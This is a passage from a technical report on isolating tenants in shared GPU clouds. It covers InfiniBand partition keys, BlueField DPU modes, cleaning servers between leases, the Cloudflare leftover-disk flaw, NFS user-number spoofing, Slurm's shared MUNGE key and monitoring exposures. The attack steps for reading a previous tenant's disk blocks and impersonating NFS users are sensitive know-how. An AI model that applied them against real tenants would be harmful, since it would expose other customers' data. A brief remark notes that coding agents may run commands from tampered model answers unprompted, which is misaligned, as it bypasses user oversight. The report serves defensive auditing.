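This is the only direct attack on a back-end boundary that any of these operators reports. The team, which works for the supercomputing centre and HPE, calls it a preliminary penetration test. The driver in the host's kernel blocked the attempt, which shows that a tenant with root inside a container cannot simply reuse a neighbour's numbers. The test does not show what happens if the tenant escapes the container and takes over the kernel.

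Containers need some of the host's software libraries to use Slingshot, but Kubernetes normally forbids them to open the host's files, so Watson and colleagues ran these jobs in a Kubernetes namespace that allows privileged containers. They acknowledge that this "presents a broad attack surface" and undermines the cluster's isolation. Running in that namespace does not make a job privileged, but anyone who managed to start a privileged container there could tamper with the driver that makes the check.

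The switches would then be the remaining barrier. With their check turned on, they should confine the attacker to VNIs that the server's own cards may use. These include the VNIs of every tenant with containers on the server, so the attacker gains much less if there is only one tenant.

To join the scheme, a job must also request a VNI in its description, which the team's templates do automatically. If the driver finds no service for a program, Slingshot's software looks for another that the program may use, so the operator must make sure that no open service remains. Friese and colleagues used such an open VNI, available to every program on the system, in their comparison runs.

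#### What the isolation costs

With small messages, the delay between two servers on Isambard-AI was about 3.11 microseconds in Kubernetes, compared with 2.22 on bare metal. The isolation did not cause this 40 percent increase. Kubernetes containers without separate VNIs were just as slow, and containers that Slurm started directly were as fast as bare metal. Large messages reached the network's full 200 gigabits per second in every case, so jobs that mostly move large blocks of data should run at nearly the same speed.

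Watson and colleagues attribute the extra 0.89 microseconds to traffic crossing the boundary of a Kubernetes network namespace. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their own account of RDMA, in which packets bypass the kernel's network code. Friese and colleagues measured the same design on two servers of another system and found a difference of no more than 1 percent, which they attribute to normal variation. The isolation appears to add little overhead in both studies, but the cause of the Kubernetes delay on Isambard-AI remains uncertain.

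A more serious limit is that at most three isolated containers can use a card at the same time. Each service takes one of the card's pools for a certain kind of queued command, and only three of these pools are open to users. A single service can manage several VNIs, so a later version might share pools between containers, but the team first needs to learn how AI programs use the card's resources. A tenant with a whole server to itself has less need to isolate individual containers.

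VNIs can also run out. In the research environment, the system released a VNI only when someone deleted the finished job's record, so completed jobs gradually used up the supply until the team set the records to expire.

### InfiniBand partitions

InfiniBand adds only about 500 nanoseconds of latency per switch, which is one reason supercomputers use it and Oracle adopted it for its clusters of NVIDIA GB200 systems. It is harder to secure than Ethernet against tenants with root, because its management traffic uses the same cables as tenant traffic.

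On an InfiniBand network, a program called the *subnet manager* discovers every device and configures the switches and cards. The InfiniBand standard requires it to communicate with the cards over the network itself, so Oracle could not keep each port closed until the server authenticated, which is what it does on Ethernet. Every tenant's server therefore starts with some connection to the system that controls the network.

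Partitions separate the tenants. Each packet carries a 16-bit *partition key* (P_Key). The lower 15 bits identify the partition, and the top bit shows whether the card is a *full* or a *limited* member of it. If *p* is the partition's number and *m* is 1 for a full member or 0 for a limited one, then:

key = 32,768 × *m* + *p*

Engineers write these keys in hexadecimal, where each digit after the "0x" stands for four bits. The same partition therefore appears under two different keys:

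| Key | In binary | Partition | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x7fff | 0111 1111 1111 1111 | 0x7fff, the default | Limited |
| 0xffff | 1111 1111 1111 1111 | 0x7fff, the default | Full |
| 0x2601 | 0010 0110 0000 0001 | 0x2601 | Limited |
| 0xa601 | 1010 0110 0000 0001 | 0x2601 | Full |

Partition numbers run from 0x1 to 0x7fff, according to Oracle's documentation for an InfiniBand switch. That leaves 32,766 for tenants after the default partition.

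Two cards can communicate if they share a partition and at least one of them is a full member. In the formula, both must have the same *p*, and their values of *m* must add up to at least 1.

Suppose tenants A and B each have their own partition, in which all their cards are full members, so each tenant's servers can communicate with each other. A and B share only the default partition, which every card must join so that the subnet manager can reach it. If the subnet manager is a full member of the default partition and the tenants are limited members, the manager can communicate with A (1 + 0 = 1) and with B, but A cannot communicate with B (0 + 0 = 0).

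If every tenant is a full member of the default partition, A can reach B (1 + 1 = 2). Their private partitions still look correct, but A can bypass them by sending packets with the default key. If A alone is made a full member by mistake, it can still reach every limited member on the network (1 + 0 = 1), although the other tenants cannot reach each other.

The unsafe arrangement is a common default. NVIDIA's manual for Unified Fabric Manager, its software for running InfiniBand networks, says that all servers' cards join the default partition as full members unless the operator changes the setting. According to the manual, the underlying subnet manager makes the cards limited members if its partition file has no rule for the default partition, but full members if it cannot find or read the file. A missing file could therefore remove the separation between tenants without interrupting anyone's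 work.

For networks with several tenants, NVIDIA's security guidelines recommend that operators give each tenant a partition and make all servers limited members of the default partition, preferably before starting the subnet manager. This takes one line in a configuration file.

### Defending InfiniBand against a tenant with root

Oracle follows this advice in its GB200 clusters. The control plane creates a partition for each customer's cluster and sends the subnet manager a list of the cards in that partition. The subnet manager then loads the list of permitted keys into both the card and the switch.

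The card's firmware checks the keys first. Root cannot install its own firmware, because the card accepts only firmware with a valid signature. The switch checks the keys again as packets enter and leave the network, and reports any packets it drops. By default, the subnet manager configures switches to check in both directions, but a configuration file from AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, shows that an operator can turn these checks off.

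#### Forged identifiers

The subnet manager identifies a card by its *GUID*, a 64-bit hardware identifier. Oracle learned that a tenant with root can change it. An attacker who copied a neighbour's GUID might be able to join the neighbour's partition. In what Oracle calls the best case, the subnet manager would detect the duplicate and disconnect both cards, which would still cut the neighbour off from the network. Root can usually change the MAC address a server presents on Ethernet too, although Oracle says a host cannot alter MAC addresses in the way it can alter GUIDs. The Ethernet design's safety therefore comes from authentication rather than from the addresses.

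Oracle addresses this with a fixed list of every link in the network. Its manufacturing teams record the GUIDs of all switches and cards while testing the racks in the factory. The control plane combines these records with the planned layout and gives the subnet manager a file listing the device expected at the other end of each switch port. If a GUID turns up at the wrong port, the subnet manager shuts down only that port, and the device that the GUID belongs to stays connected. Oracle automated updates to the list so that it stays accurate as technicians replace faulty parts.

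#### False management commands

A tenant could also try to act as the subnet manager and send configuration commands to the switches. Devices can be set to ignore any change sent without a 64-bit *management key* (M_Key). Oracle says that most operators use one key for the whole network, but that it gives each of its own switches and cards a different key and changes the keys daily. A key extracted from one card would not work on the other devices and would expire within a day.

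According to NVIDIA's manual, the subnet manager can produce a separate key for each port by hashing the port's GUID with a master key. The master key defaults to 1 if the operator doesn't choose one. With that default, an attacker who knew the formula might be able to work out other devices' keys, because GUIDs are not secret. It seems wise to set a secret master key before turning this feature on.

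The card's firmware adds another barrier, which Oracle calls the SMP firewall, that stops the tenant's operating system from sending subnet-management packets. Oracle locks this setting with a private key before it hands over the server, so a tenant with root access cannot change it. The firewall should keep working even if the real subnet manager is temporarily absent. To stop an impostor from taking over, Oracle also runs its subnet manager at the highest priority and requires any replacement to present another key.

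#### Too many questions

Tenants still need to query the subnet manager about routes and services, and the firewall lets these queries through. A tenant could flood the manager with them, so Oracle limits how many the manager accepts in total and from each server.

Some requests are risky even in small numbers because the answers describe other machines. Oracle requires an *administration key* (SA_Key) for sensitive requests, such as those for GUIDs. NVIDIA's software is less strict by default. According to NVIDIA's manual, it rejects a request with a wrong key but treats one with no key as "untrusted" rather than rejecting it. Operators can turn on a stricter mode that limits the information available to untrusted requests.

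InfiniBand also has keys for vendor diagnostic tools and for SHARP, a feature that lets switches combine results from the GPUs of many servers as the data passes through. NVIDIA's setup guide for cloud operators lists settings for a network with several tenants, including limited default membership, a separate management key for each port and a random administration key.

Oracle's account is unusually detailed, but it comes from the company itself and includes no test results. The defences also depend heavily on the card's firmware, which enforces the SMP firewall and the first check on partition keys. A tenant who found a flaw in that firmware would still have to get past the switch's check on partition keys and the management keys on other devices.

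### Two misconfigured fabrics

Operators had left such settings unconfigured on the networks that SemiAnalysis tested. Its testers needed only a standard package of InfiniBand diagnostic tools, not an exploit, and one provider had already installed the package on the login server.

On the network where the subnet manager listed 532 endpoints for the testers, their servers had the key 0xa601, which made them full members of their own partition, 0x2601. But the servers also still had the key 0xffff, which made them full members of the default partition. The list showed other customers' names and the provider's internal partitions. The testers stopped there and told the provider to delete the default key and change the administration key.

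According to NVIDIA's manual, the subnet manager always creates the default key's partition, so the operator cannot delete it. The practical remedy is to make tenants limited members. That alone might not hide the list, since a limited member can still send requests to the subnet manager. The operator also has to restrict which requests the subnet manager answers.

On the other network, the testers had four servers and could see 80. Nanos and colleagues write that their servers were full members of partitions 0x7001 and 0x7fff. These are partition numbers, and a full member's keys for them would be 0xf001 and 0xffff. The operator had set no management key and explained that the cluster was not yet fully prepared for production. The testers' servers could not exchange a simple test message with each other, though they could discover everyone else's servers.

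| | 532 endpoints visible | 80 servers visible |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's own partition | Full member | Full member, but its servers could not reach each other |
| Default partition | Full member | Full member |
| Other setting left undone | Administration key | Management key |

Full membership of the default partition is the starting setting in NVIDIA's fabric manager, so both operators may have left it unchanged, though SemiAnalysis doesn't say which software they used. Neither test showed that a tenant could read another's data, which would also have required an RDMA connection and a valid remote key. But the testers did learn who the other tenants were and where to find them on the network. A missing management key could be worse, because it may let a tenant change how devices work.

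The failed test message suggests that operators can check whether a tenant's servers are able to reach each other and nothing else. A provider that tests only the connections that should work will miss this kind of fault, although in this case even those connections failed.

Providers may also be reluctant to discuss such faults. In April 2026 one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a sentence about endpoints that SemiAnalysis testers had been able to see in November 2025. The team was worried about the brand and said engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis corrected the date of the test and kept the sentence.

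### Keeping several networks in step

A tenant's private environment usually spans more than one of these networks. It may have a VXLAN on the front end, a partition key on the back end and, in rack-scale systems, an NVLink partition that determines which GPUs can share memory traffic. Each has its own controller, which has no information about the other controllers.

When an operator moves a server from tenant A to tenant B, the front-end switches may change before the InfiniBand network does. The server then briefly belongs to B on one network and to A on the other, so B could have root on a machine with a working back-end connection to A's servers. Netris warns of these short windows, and of the opposite problem when an operator has to undo a failed change on every network. It does not say how long the windows last or whether anyone has exploited one.

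An operator can avoid the overlap by removing the server from all of A's networks, checking that each change has taken effect, and only then adding it to B's. Oracle regularly compares its control plane's records with the subnet manager's settings to find differences. Netris, which sells software for this, recommends running such checks continuously across all the networks. An operator could write its own software, but the manual work on HPE's system shows how easily some steps can be left unautomated.

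### What separated tenants still share

Even a private network that works correctly does not guarantee each tenant a share of the hardware. When containers from several tenants use one network card, each tenant can create many endpoints and register many memory regions. The card keeps details of these in a small cache, so a tenant that fills the cache can slow its neighbours down without sending them any packets.

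*MTRDMA* (2026) measured an attack that cut a victim's performance by 94.5 percent. Limiting how many endpoints and memory regions each tenant could create reduced the loss to 0.08 percent. The paper's system supports up to 256 tenants and needs no change to the kernel, the driver or the network card's firmware. *SR-IOV*, a common way to divide a card into several virtual ones, does not by itself prevent the problem.

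The limits work by intercepting requests from the tenant's programs before they reach the driver. *MTRDMA* assumes that the operator manages the software in which those programs run, but a tenant with root on the host could remove the interception, just as it could remove a firewall.

Tenants with whole servers avoid this attack because they don't share cards, but they still share switches. InfiniBand and RoCE training networks make senders wait when a switch is full, rather than dropping packets. A queue at one busy port can therefore spread back through the network and delay other tenants' traffic, even when every partition key and VXLAN number is correct.

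## What one tenant can leave behind for the next

Tenants who rent whole servers can affect each other even if they never run at the same time, because the operator rents the same machines to someone else when a lease ends. Switches and hypervisors separate tenants who use the cluster at the same time, but isolation between successive tenants depends on how well the operator cleans each server between leases.

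The next tenant may find *residual data*, such as model weights or passwords that the previous tenant did not erase. The previous tenant may also gain *persistence* by leaving altered software in a part of the machine that the operator does not clean. That software could then spy on the next tenant throughout its lease.

Some operators pass machines from one tenant to the next without a fresh installation. Nanos and colleagues found this practice on the cluster where they later demonstrated an attack from one tenant on another. They link it to a lack of automation for installing firmware and operating systems.

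### What survives a new operating system

Reinstalling the operating system replaces the files on a server's boot drive, but it can leave the firmware, the BMC, the DPUs, the other drives and the contents of memory unchanged.

The motherboard, GPUs, network cards and drives each store their own firmware, and a bare-metal tenant may have rewritten some of it. The operator can clean a device by reinstalling the approved firmware. Checking the version number is not enough, because altered firmware can report any number. Better evidence comes from hardware that checks a signature before it accepts firmware, as on Oracle's network cards, or from a signed attestation report. But an old version with a known flaw also carries a valid signature, so the operator has to block downgrades too.

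The BMC keeps its own firmware and list of users. A tenant who gained administrator rights on it could add an account or change which system the server starts from, and reinstalling the operating system would not undo either change. Some providers had left their BMC networks open, which let Nanos and colleagues see information about other tenants.

To clean a BMC, the operator restores its factory settings, reinstalls its firmware and sets a new password, all from the management network. The operator can then compare the accounts and settings with a stored list. However, the old firmware usually carries out the update, so a tampered BMC might report success without installing anything. Some servers have a separate chip that checks the BMC's firmware before it starts. Without one, the operator can do little to prove that a BMC is clean, and the best protection is to keep tenants from reaching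 it.

Deleting files or reformatting a drive usually removes the index and leaves the data in place. Overwriting the drive takes longer and can miss the spare areas that flash drives hold in reserve. Many data-centre drives encrypt everything they store, so the operator can make the data unreadable in seconds by having the drive destroy its key. The operator can confirm that the old contents are gone by comparing a sample of blocks read before and after. Tenants can also encrypt local files with a key that they never write to the drive.

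Main memory and GPU memory lose their contents soon after the power goes off, but a restart that keeps the power on may leave some data behind. The eight GPUs in a DGX B300 have about 2.3 terabytes of memory. The operator cannot rely on the tenant's GPU driver to clear it, because a tenant with root access can replace the driver. Cutting the power for a minute or more should clear the memory, and the operator can check at the rack's power unit that the server stopped drawing current. When tenants take turns on one GPU, the power stays on between them, so the host's driver has to clear memory before giving it to another program.

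### The computer inside the network card

A server built to NVIDIA's blueprint also has two BlueField DPUs, each with Arm processor cores, memory, a Linux system, a management port and its own BMC. The server, the two DPUs and their three BMCs make six computers, and reinstalling the server's operating system cleans only one of them.

Operators put network rules on the DPU because all the server's front-end traffic passes through it and the tenant's operating system does not run there. This also leaves the server's main processors free for the tenant.

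According to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, a software switch on the card's Arm cores examines the first packet of each new connection. It can then write a rule into the card's switching hardware, which handles the later packets without involving the Arm cores. When the server starts, the card blocks the server's network access until the software switch has loaded its rules.

#### What the default lets the server do

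NVIDIA ships BlueField DPUs in a mode it calls "host-trusted", in which the server's administrator can also manage the card. Root on the server can use a private link called *RShim* to restart the card's Arm cores and install a new operating system on them, so a password on the card's existing Linux system offers little protection.

Root can also switch the card to *NIC mode* from the server's command line, unless the operator has locked that option. In NIC mode the card works as an ordinary network adapter, and the Arm cores of a BlueField-3 are inactive. A tenant could therefore disable the operator's software switch by changing one setting and resetting the card, without having to find a flaw in the switch.

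How much a tenant gains by controlling the DPU depends on the rest of the network. If the neighbouring physical switch assigns each port to a private network, the tenant stays inside its own. If the operator relies on the DPU to label packets, the tenant could label its packets as another customer's. The tenant could also leave a program on the DPU that copies or alters the next tenant's front-end traffic, which includes logins, training data and checkpoints. Encrypting that traffic between the server and the storage system would protect its contents.

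The default suits a company that runs its own software on its own servers, because the same staff manage both the server and the DPU and can conveniently install the DPU's software from the server. But when a bare-metal tenant is the server's administrator, that tenant can change or remove the DPU's rules.

#### What zero-trust mode removes

*Zero-trust mode* keeps the software switch on the Arm cores but stops the server from managing the card. The operator can restrict five functions, each separately:

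| Restricted function | What the server can no longer do |
|---|---|
| RShim | Reach the Arm cores through the private link |
| Firmware flashing | Replace the card's firmware |
| Port ownership | Make itself the owner of the card's network port |
| Hardware counters | Read the card's counts of its own activity |
| Tracer | Use the card's tracing function |

The server cannot turn zero-trust mode off. Only someone with access to the Arm cores or the card's BMC can do that, so the operator has to keep tenants off the management network as well.

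An operator can still get the change wrong. According to NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, a manual for the tool that sets these restrictions, they take effect immediately, except that closing RShim requires a power cycle. An operator who runs the command and hands over the server without cutting the power leaves RShim, the most dangerous link, open. The example command in *Modes of Operation* also has options for four of the five functions but not for firmware flashing, so the operator should try to flash the card from the server and confirm that the attempt fails.

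The status query that NVIDIA documents for the card's BMC cannot confirm that zero-trust mode is on, because it returns only DPU mode or NIC mode, and zero-trust is a variation of DPU mode. A query from the server is more informative, because it marks the setting as read-only when zero-trust mode is on. A tenant with root can run that query on the day it receives the server.

Zero-trust mode does not remove anything an earlier tenant installed, so the operator needs to clean the card as well as lock it. The mode also does not work in NIC mode, the default for the BlueField-3 SuperNICs that NVIDIA sells for back-end networks. Those cards need other protection, such as the signed firmware and locked settings that Oracle uses. Flaws in the card's own software may also remain. Nanos and colleagues point to CVE-2025-23299, a memory error in a BlueField management interface that might let a highly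 privileged local user run code. NVIDIA does not link the flaw to RShim in its notice.

### What the audit found on real servers

A tenant on a properly configured cloud should find no RShim link on its server. In 2026, Nanos and colleagues looked for one at "only a handful of providers" and found it open to a tenant on at least one host at a commercial provider. They do not say how many hosts they checked, so no rate can be calculated. They also do not report logging in to the DPU or changing it.

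NVIDIA's documentation supports the audit's explanation of why this matters. It lists DPU mode as host-trusted and as the default for DPUs, and it gives the same five restrictions as the audit. The audit calls the host "misconfigured", but an operator can end up with an open link just by keeping the default settings. Other clouds, especially those with little experience of DPUs, could therefore plausibly have the same fault, though one case cannot confirm this.

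Nanos and colleagues advise operators, mainly of bare-metal clouds, to check the mode of every DPU, close RShim or at least block flashing, and reinstall the card's system and firmware between tenants.

### Leftover data on Cloudflare's disks

In September 2026, a flaw in Cloudflare Containers showed that a tenant may not need control of the hardware to read data a previous tenant left behind. The service runs customers' programs in containers on servers that many accounts share. The same flaw affected Cloudflare Sandboxes, which runs on Containers and which the company sells as a safe place for untrusted code, including code written by AI agents.

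The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026) traces the flaw to *thin provisioning*, a Linux feature that gives a container's disk physical space only as the container writes to it. The space comes in 64-kilobyte blocks from a pool that all the customers on the server share. When Cloudflare deleted a container, its blocks went back to the pool.

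Linux normally wipes a block before giving it to a new disk, but Cloudflare had turned wiping off for this pool. Oren Yomtov and other researchers at the security company Accomplish used this as follows:

1. They started a container and wrote 4 kilobytes to an unused part of its disk. The server took a whole block from the pool to hold them.
2. They read the block directly from the disk, bypassing the file system, which would normally hide the parts they had not written.
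3. The other 60 kilobytes still held whatever a previous container had stored there.

This worked in 18 of 24 attempts, each on a server that Cloudflare chose. The researchers found leftover data on 20 of 22 physical machines across four continents. They recovered directory listings, complete small databases, browser profiles and files of credentials. They say their scripts reported only counts and file formats, and Cloudflare says the researchers later deleted the data.

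An attacker could not choose a victim, and the researchers did not show that they could change live data or stop anyone's program. But a patient attacker could have repeated the attempt for the price of a few containers, and one working password can be worth more than a large amount of random data. The researchers count the flaw among their escapes from code sandboxes, though the method did not involve breaking out of the container. They read their own disk, so the boundary between running containers could have worked perfectly and still not stopped them.

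#### Why the repair took two steps

Yomtov reported the flaw on 4 September. Cloudflare turned wiping back on, and the researchers confirmed on 14 September that their method no longer worked. Wiping protected only blocks handed out after it was turned back on. Blocks already attached to running containers could still hold old data, and so could each server's cache of prepared container images, which new containers inherit. Cloudflare therefore replaced every running container's disk, cleared the caches and restarted servers during quiet hours. It finished on 19 September, and Cloudflare (2026) published its account five days later.

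Cloudflare searched its records of disk activity for the same pattern and found only the researchers' tests and its own. This is reassuring but incomplete, because the search covered only one method and the records Cloudflare had kept. According to The Hacker News, the company has not said how far back those records go or when it turned wiping off. The researchers also say that another product, Browser Run, used the same disk setup, but Cloudflare does not mention Browser Run in its account.

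The open-source cloud system OpenStack has had the same fault. Its bug report *ScaleIO (thin) volumes contain previous data (follow-up to 1699573)* describes new virtual disks that could contain data from deleted ones. An earlier repair had covered only disks that reserve all their space in advance, but thinly provisioned disks had the same problem. In both cases the first repair left some old data accessible, so an operator should repeat the attack on every type of disk and cache it offers. The Accomplish method can serve as an inexpensive routine test if the operator uses two accounts of its own and writes a recognisable pattern from one of them.

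### Handing a server to the next tenant

Cleaning a whole server works best from the lowest layer upwards. A BMC can control how the server starts, and a DPU can sit on the path by which the new operating system arrives. If either is still under a former tenant's control, it may be able to tamper with everything the operator installs afterwards. A careful handover of a bare-metal server could follow this order:

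| Step | Check |
|---|---|
| 1. Remove the server from all the old tenant's networks and connect it to a maintenance network | Every network's controller shows the change, and the server cannot reach its former neighbours |
| 2. Cut the power to empty the memory | The rack's power unit shows that the server draws no current |
| 3. Reset the BMC and reinstall its firmware | A separate chip accepts the firmware, and accounts and settings match the stored list |
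| 4. Reinstall each DPU's firmware and system from the management network, then turn on zero-trust mode | The card's software matches the approved version |
| 5. Reinstall or verify all other firmware | Signed reports match approved versions, where the devices can produce them |
| 6. Erase the drives | Sampled blocks no longer return their old contents |
| 7. Cut the power again and start a trusted test system | The test system finds no RShim link, cannot flash the DPU and cannot reach the BMC |
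| 8. Install the new tenant's system and join its networks | The server can reach the tenant's other machines and approved services, and nothing else |

Oracle has automated part of the first step. When a customer gives up a server, the control plane removes the server's network cards from the customer's InfiniBand partition. Step 7 cuts the power a second time because RShim stays open until the card loses power.

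The checks in steps 1, 7 and 8 are the easiest to trust, because the operator tries the forbidden action and sees whether it fails. Steps 3 to 5 depend partly on what devices report about themselves. If the hardware cannot sign its reports, the operator has to accept some uncertainty in those steps or restrict the machines to known tenants.

#### The cost in idle accelerators

A server earns nothing while the operator cleans it. If a handover takes *h* hours and the average lease lasts *L* hours, the share of time lost is:

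share lost = *h* / (*L* + *h*)

If the whole sequence took two hours, each handover would use up 256 accelerator-hours for the sixteen-server job described earlier. The share of accelerator time lost would be about 0.3 percent with 30-day leases, 8 percent with one-day leases and 67 percent with one-hour leases.

Full cleaning therefore adds little to the cost of the long leases that large training jobs need. Automating the eight steps probably costs more, but technicians who do them by hand on hundreds of servers will be slow and make mistakes. A cloud that already installs servers automatically can add the DPU and the BMC to the same process.

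For rentals of a few hours, it is better for the operator to prevent changes than to undo them. If tenants work in virtual machines and cannot write to any firmware, the operator only needs to clean memory and disks after each tenant and can save the full sequence for scheduled maintenance. The operator can also offer a returned server to the same tenant first, since the server needs no cleaning if nobody else has used it. A provider that rents bare metal by the hour can do neither for a new customer. It has to charge for the idle time or pass on a machine it has not fully checked, and the customer cannot easily tell which it has done.

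## Services that all tenants use: schedulers, storage and monitoring

Even if a tenant's server is clean and its networks are correctly separated, another tenant may be able to read its files through the storage system. Schedulers, Kubernetes control planes and monitoring systems carry the same risk, because all these services have access to data from every tenant. If one of them sends tenant B's data to tenant A, the network cannot prevent it, because the reply travels over a permitted connection. Isolation then depends on whether the service correctly identifies the tenant making the request and returns only data that tenant is allowed to see.

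Several of these services were designed for computing centres where only staff have root. They rely on each machine to report which user sent a request, so a tenant with root can make its machine report any user.

### File servers that accept a user number

NFS (Network File System) lets many machines use directories on one file server. According to the manual for Linux's NFS server, nfs-utils' *exports.man*, the server uses the numbers that identify the user and their groups in each request to decide who may open a file. The requesting machine's kernel fills in those numbers, and in the default mode the server cannot check them cryptographically.

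This works when users cannot control the kernel. Suppose instead that tenant A has root on its servers, and that user 2001 of tenant B keeps a private checkpoint in a directory that A's servers can also reach:

1. A's administrator creates a local account with the number 2001, which needs nobody else's permission.
2. The administrator switches to that account and tries to open B's checkpoint. A's kernel sends the request with the number 2001.
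3. The file server compares 2001 with the number of the file's owner, finds that they match and returns the checkpoint.

Red Hat's *File Permissions* warns that anyone with root on a client can reach any user's files on an NFS share in this way. The server's standard precautions do not prevent this. *Root squashing*, which is on by default, changes user 0 to an unprivileged user, usually number 65534, but the attacker acted as user 2001. The server also accepts ordinary requests only from network ports below 1024, but Linux normally reserves those ports for root, and the tenant has root.

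An operator can give each tenant its own directory and list the network addresses that may use it. But if several tenants' directories are on the same file system, the server does not by default check that a requested file is inside the permitted directory, because the developers found that this check caused more problems than it solved. A tenant with root access who guessed the internal identifier of a neighbour's file might be able to open it. Giving each tenant a separate file system avoids the problem, and the Swiss centre CSCS did this for PSI on Alps.

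NFS can also require Kerberos, a login system in which users prove their identity with cryptographic tickets. The IETF, which sets internet standards, says many sites still use plain numbers because setting up keys for every machine takes a lot of work, and because Kerberos makes it difficult for a cloud company to control the identity of machines while tenants manage their own users, as it may want to do. Kerberos tickets also expire within hours, while a service may run for much longer.

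A 2022 standard encrypts NFS traffic and lets the server verify the client machine, but the client still chooses which user number to send. *Remote Procedure Call Identity Squashing via x.509 Certificate Fields* (Macklem and Lever, 2026) proposes putting a user's identity in the machine's certificate. The server would then treat every plain request on that connection as coming from that user and ignore the number in the request. The proposal is still a draft, and a server that does not support it would probably ignore the new certificate field and accept the client's number as before.

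In the SemiAnalysis audit, Nanos and colleagues also found storage faults. Some storage servers did not correctly check who could use which volume, so the auditors could see information about other tenants. On other systems, customers could reach the operator's underlying storage network.

### The Sanger Institute's remedy for Lustre

Lustre is a fast file system that spreads data over many servers, and supercomputers often use it. The Sanger Institute, a genome research centre in England, wanted to offer it to projects that had root access to their own virtual machines. The institute recognised that these users could bypass Lustre's file permissions by sending false user IDs, and in 2017 it described a pilot system that no longer relied on the IDs they sent.

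The system uses a Lustre *nodemap*, which applies a set of rules to all requests from a given range of network addresses. In the pilot's example, a project called "cpg" has the directory /cpg and the user ID 32769. Lustre treats every request from the project's machines as coming from user 32769, even if a program claims to be root (user ID 0) or another user. The machines can open only /cpg, which appears to them as the whole file system.

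The network has to guarantee that a request really comes from the project's address range. By 2021, Sanger was giving each virtual machine a second network connection only for Lustre traffic, and switches outside the tenant's control filtered that traffic. In a test on a physical server, access through nodemaps was about as fast as ordinary access.

The filter in Sanger's sample configuration checks that an address belongs to one of the institute's divisions, each of which contains many projects, but not that it belongs to the project that sent the packet. Sanger had also turned off the OpenStack setting that normally stops virtual machines from using false addresses on these networks. A tenant could therefore probably send packets under a neighbour's address, although the replies would go to the neighbour, making it hard to open a working connection. A separate rule for each project would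 be safer but would use more of the switches' limited rule memory, which Sanger was trying to save.

The design has other limits:

- All members of a project can reach all its files, so it cannot keep two users of the same project apart.
- The supplier supported 32 nodemaps per file system, while Sanger had almost 200 projects.
- Lustre's servers did not all apply new settings at the same time. Sanger's script now sets the address range and restrictions first, waits for them to take effect on the other servers, and only then assigns the directory and user number.

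Sanger also allows traffic from its cloud to its main computing systems only if the server authenticates the user, so it bars NFS for that traffic. Its published tests cover permissions and speed but do not include an attempt by one project to reach another's directory.

### Slurm's shared key

Slurm faces a similar problem when a user submits a job, because its controller receives the request from another machine and must know which user sent it. Many clusters use a program called MUNGE for this. A background program on the user's machine finds the user's number, adds the time, protects both with a secret key and returns a *credential*, which the user's command sends to the controller. The protection includes a code that depends on the whole message:

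code = *f*(key, user number, group number, time, message)

The controller's copy of MUNGE uses the same key to check that nobody has changed the credential since it was created. It also rejects credentials that the same machine has already accepted and those that have expired, which happens after five minutes by default.

Anyone who has the MUNGE key can forge a credential for any user number, so a credential proves only that it came from a machine that has the key. *Authentication Plugins*, by Slurm's developer SchedMD, says the key must be on the controller, the accounting database, every compute server and every machine from which users submit jobs. Its instructions make the key file readable only by MUNGE's own account, but root can still read it. A tenant with root may not need to copy the key, since it can switch to another user's number and request a credential from the local MUNGE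 program.

Slurm's newer built-in alternative, available since version 23.11, also requires the same key on all these machines. Later versions can hold several keys so that operators can replace a key without restarting the whole cluster at once, but every server still needs the current one.

*CVE-2026-25506 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a memory error in MUNGE, present up to version 0.5.17, that let a local attacker extract the key and then impersonate any user, including root, to services that relied on it. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, rated the flaw high risk in a February warning to its sites. On an unpatched cluster, an attacker needed only a local account to obtain the key, which a tenant with root already has. A stolen key still works after the software is updated, so a site that suspects theft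 also has to replace the key.

If two tenants with root access share a Slurm cluster, either can submit jobs as the other's users. Slurm would run those jobs with the victim's access to files. A tenant could also use root's user ID to cancel everyone's jobs or change the scheduler's settings. Each tenant with root access therefore needs its own controller, database and key, which fits NVIDIA's description of Slurm as a single-tenant platform.

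With separate schedulers, no single queue can fill one tenant's idle servers with another tenant's jobs, so the operator has to move whole servers between tenants and clean them each time. Slurm can also accept signed tokens from users' machines, so an operator might be able to give tenants root on the machines they submit jobs from without giving them the key. This would not help a tenant that needs root on the compute servers.

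### Running code in another tenant's containers

The most serious finding in the SemiAnalysis audit concerned a provider that gave its tenants separate Kubernetes control planes with vCluster but ran their containers on shared nodes. After seeing the names of other tenants' namespaces, Nanos and colleagues found three more faults:

- *All the installed software was at least two years out of date.* This included NVIDIA's GPU Operator. Versions that old would predate the July 2025 fix for the container escape that Wiz found.
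- *The cluster did not correctly block connections between tenants.* It should have refused every connection that no rule allowed.
- *Every server's kubelet had a public internet address.* A kubelet can start containers and run commands inside them, so only the control plane and the operator should be able to reach it.

Together, the faults created three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in its environment. The testers carried out one against a second tenant that the provider had set up for them. They do not say which faults this attack used or whether the kubelets required a login, so it is unclear how much each fault contributed.

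One of the real tenants on this cluster sold access to open AI models, both directly and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers. According to Nanos and colleagues, other tenants could have read its customers' prompts. An attacker might also have changed the models' answers. Altered answers are especially dangerous for people who use AI coding agents, because an agent may run a command in the answer without asking anyone. The attacker could then run code on the computer of someone who had never heard of the cluster's operator.

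The testers followed up several times over a few months before the provider fixed the faults, mainly by upgrading vCluster and adopting its recommended design.

#### The software maker's reply

vCluster says the provider configured its software against its documentation, which tells clouds with outside customers to use private nodes. It also thinks the provider's mistake is common. Providers usually understand that each tenant needs its own control plane, but often believe that policies are enough to separate the containers. Even private nodes, vCluster adds, need a separate network for each tenant.

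The reply is fair about the design but omits the timing. If the provider's copy of vCluster was as old as the testers reported, it dated from 2024 or earlier. Private nodes became generally available only in August 2025, so the provider could not have chosen them when it installed that version. It could still have given each tenant a separate cluster, and it had time to upgrade before the audit.

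### One monitoring key for every tenant

Operators collect measurements from servers so that they and their customers can spot faults. Many use Prometheus, which stores the measurements, and Grafana, which displays them as charts. At one provider, the testers rented four servers and received a Grafana dashboard that also showed someone else's machine. The provider corrected the display.

The testers then found a larger fault in how their dashboard fetched data from Prometheus. It used a key that could read every tenant's records, and only the dashboard limited what they saw. When they used the key to query Prometheus directly, they received data about all the other tenants, including banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where the test took place. Nanos and colleagues report that the provider fixed the exposure within a week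 and that their own check confirmed the fix.

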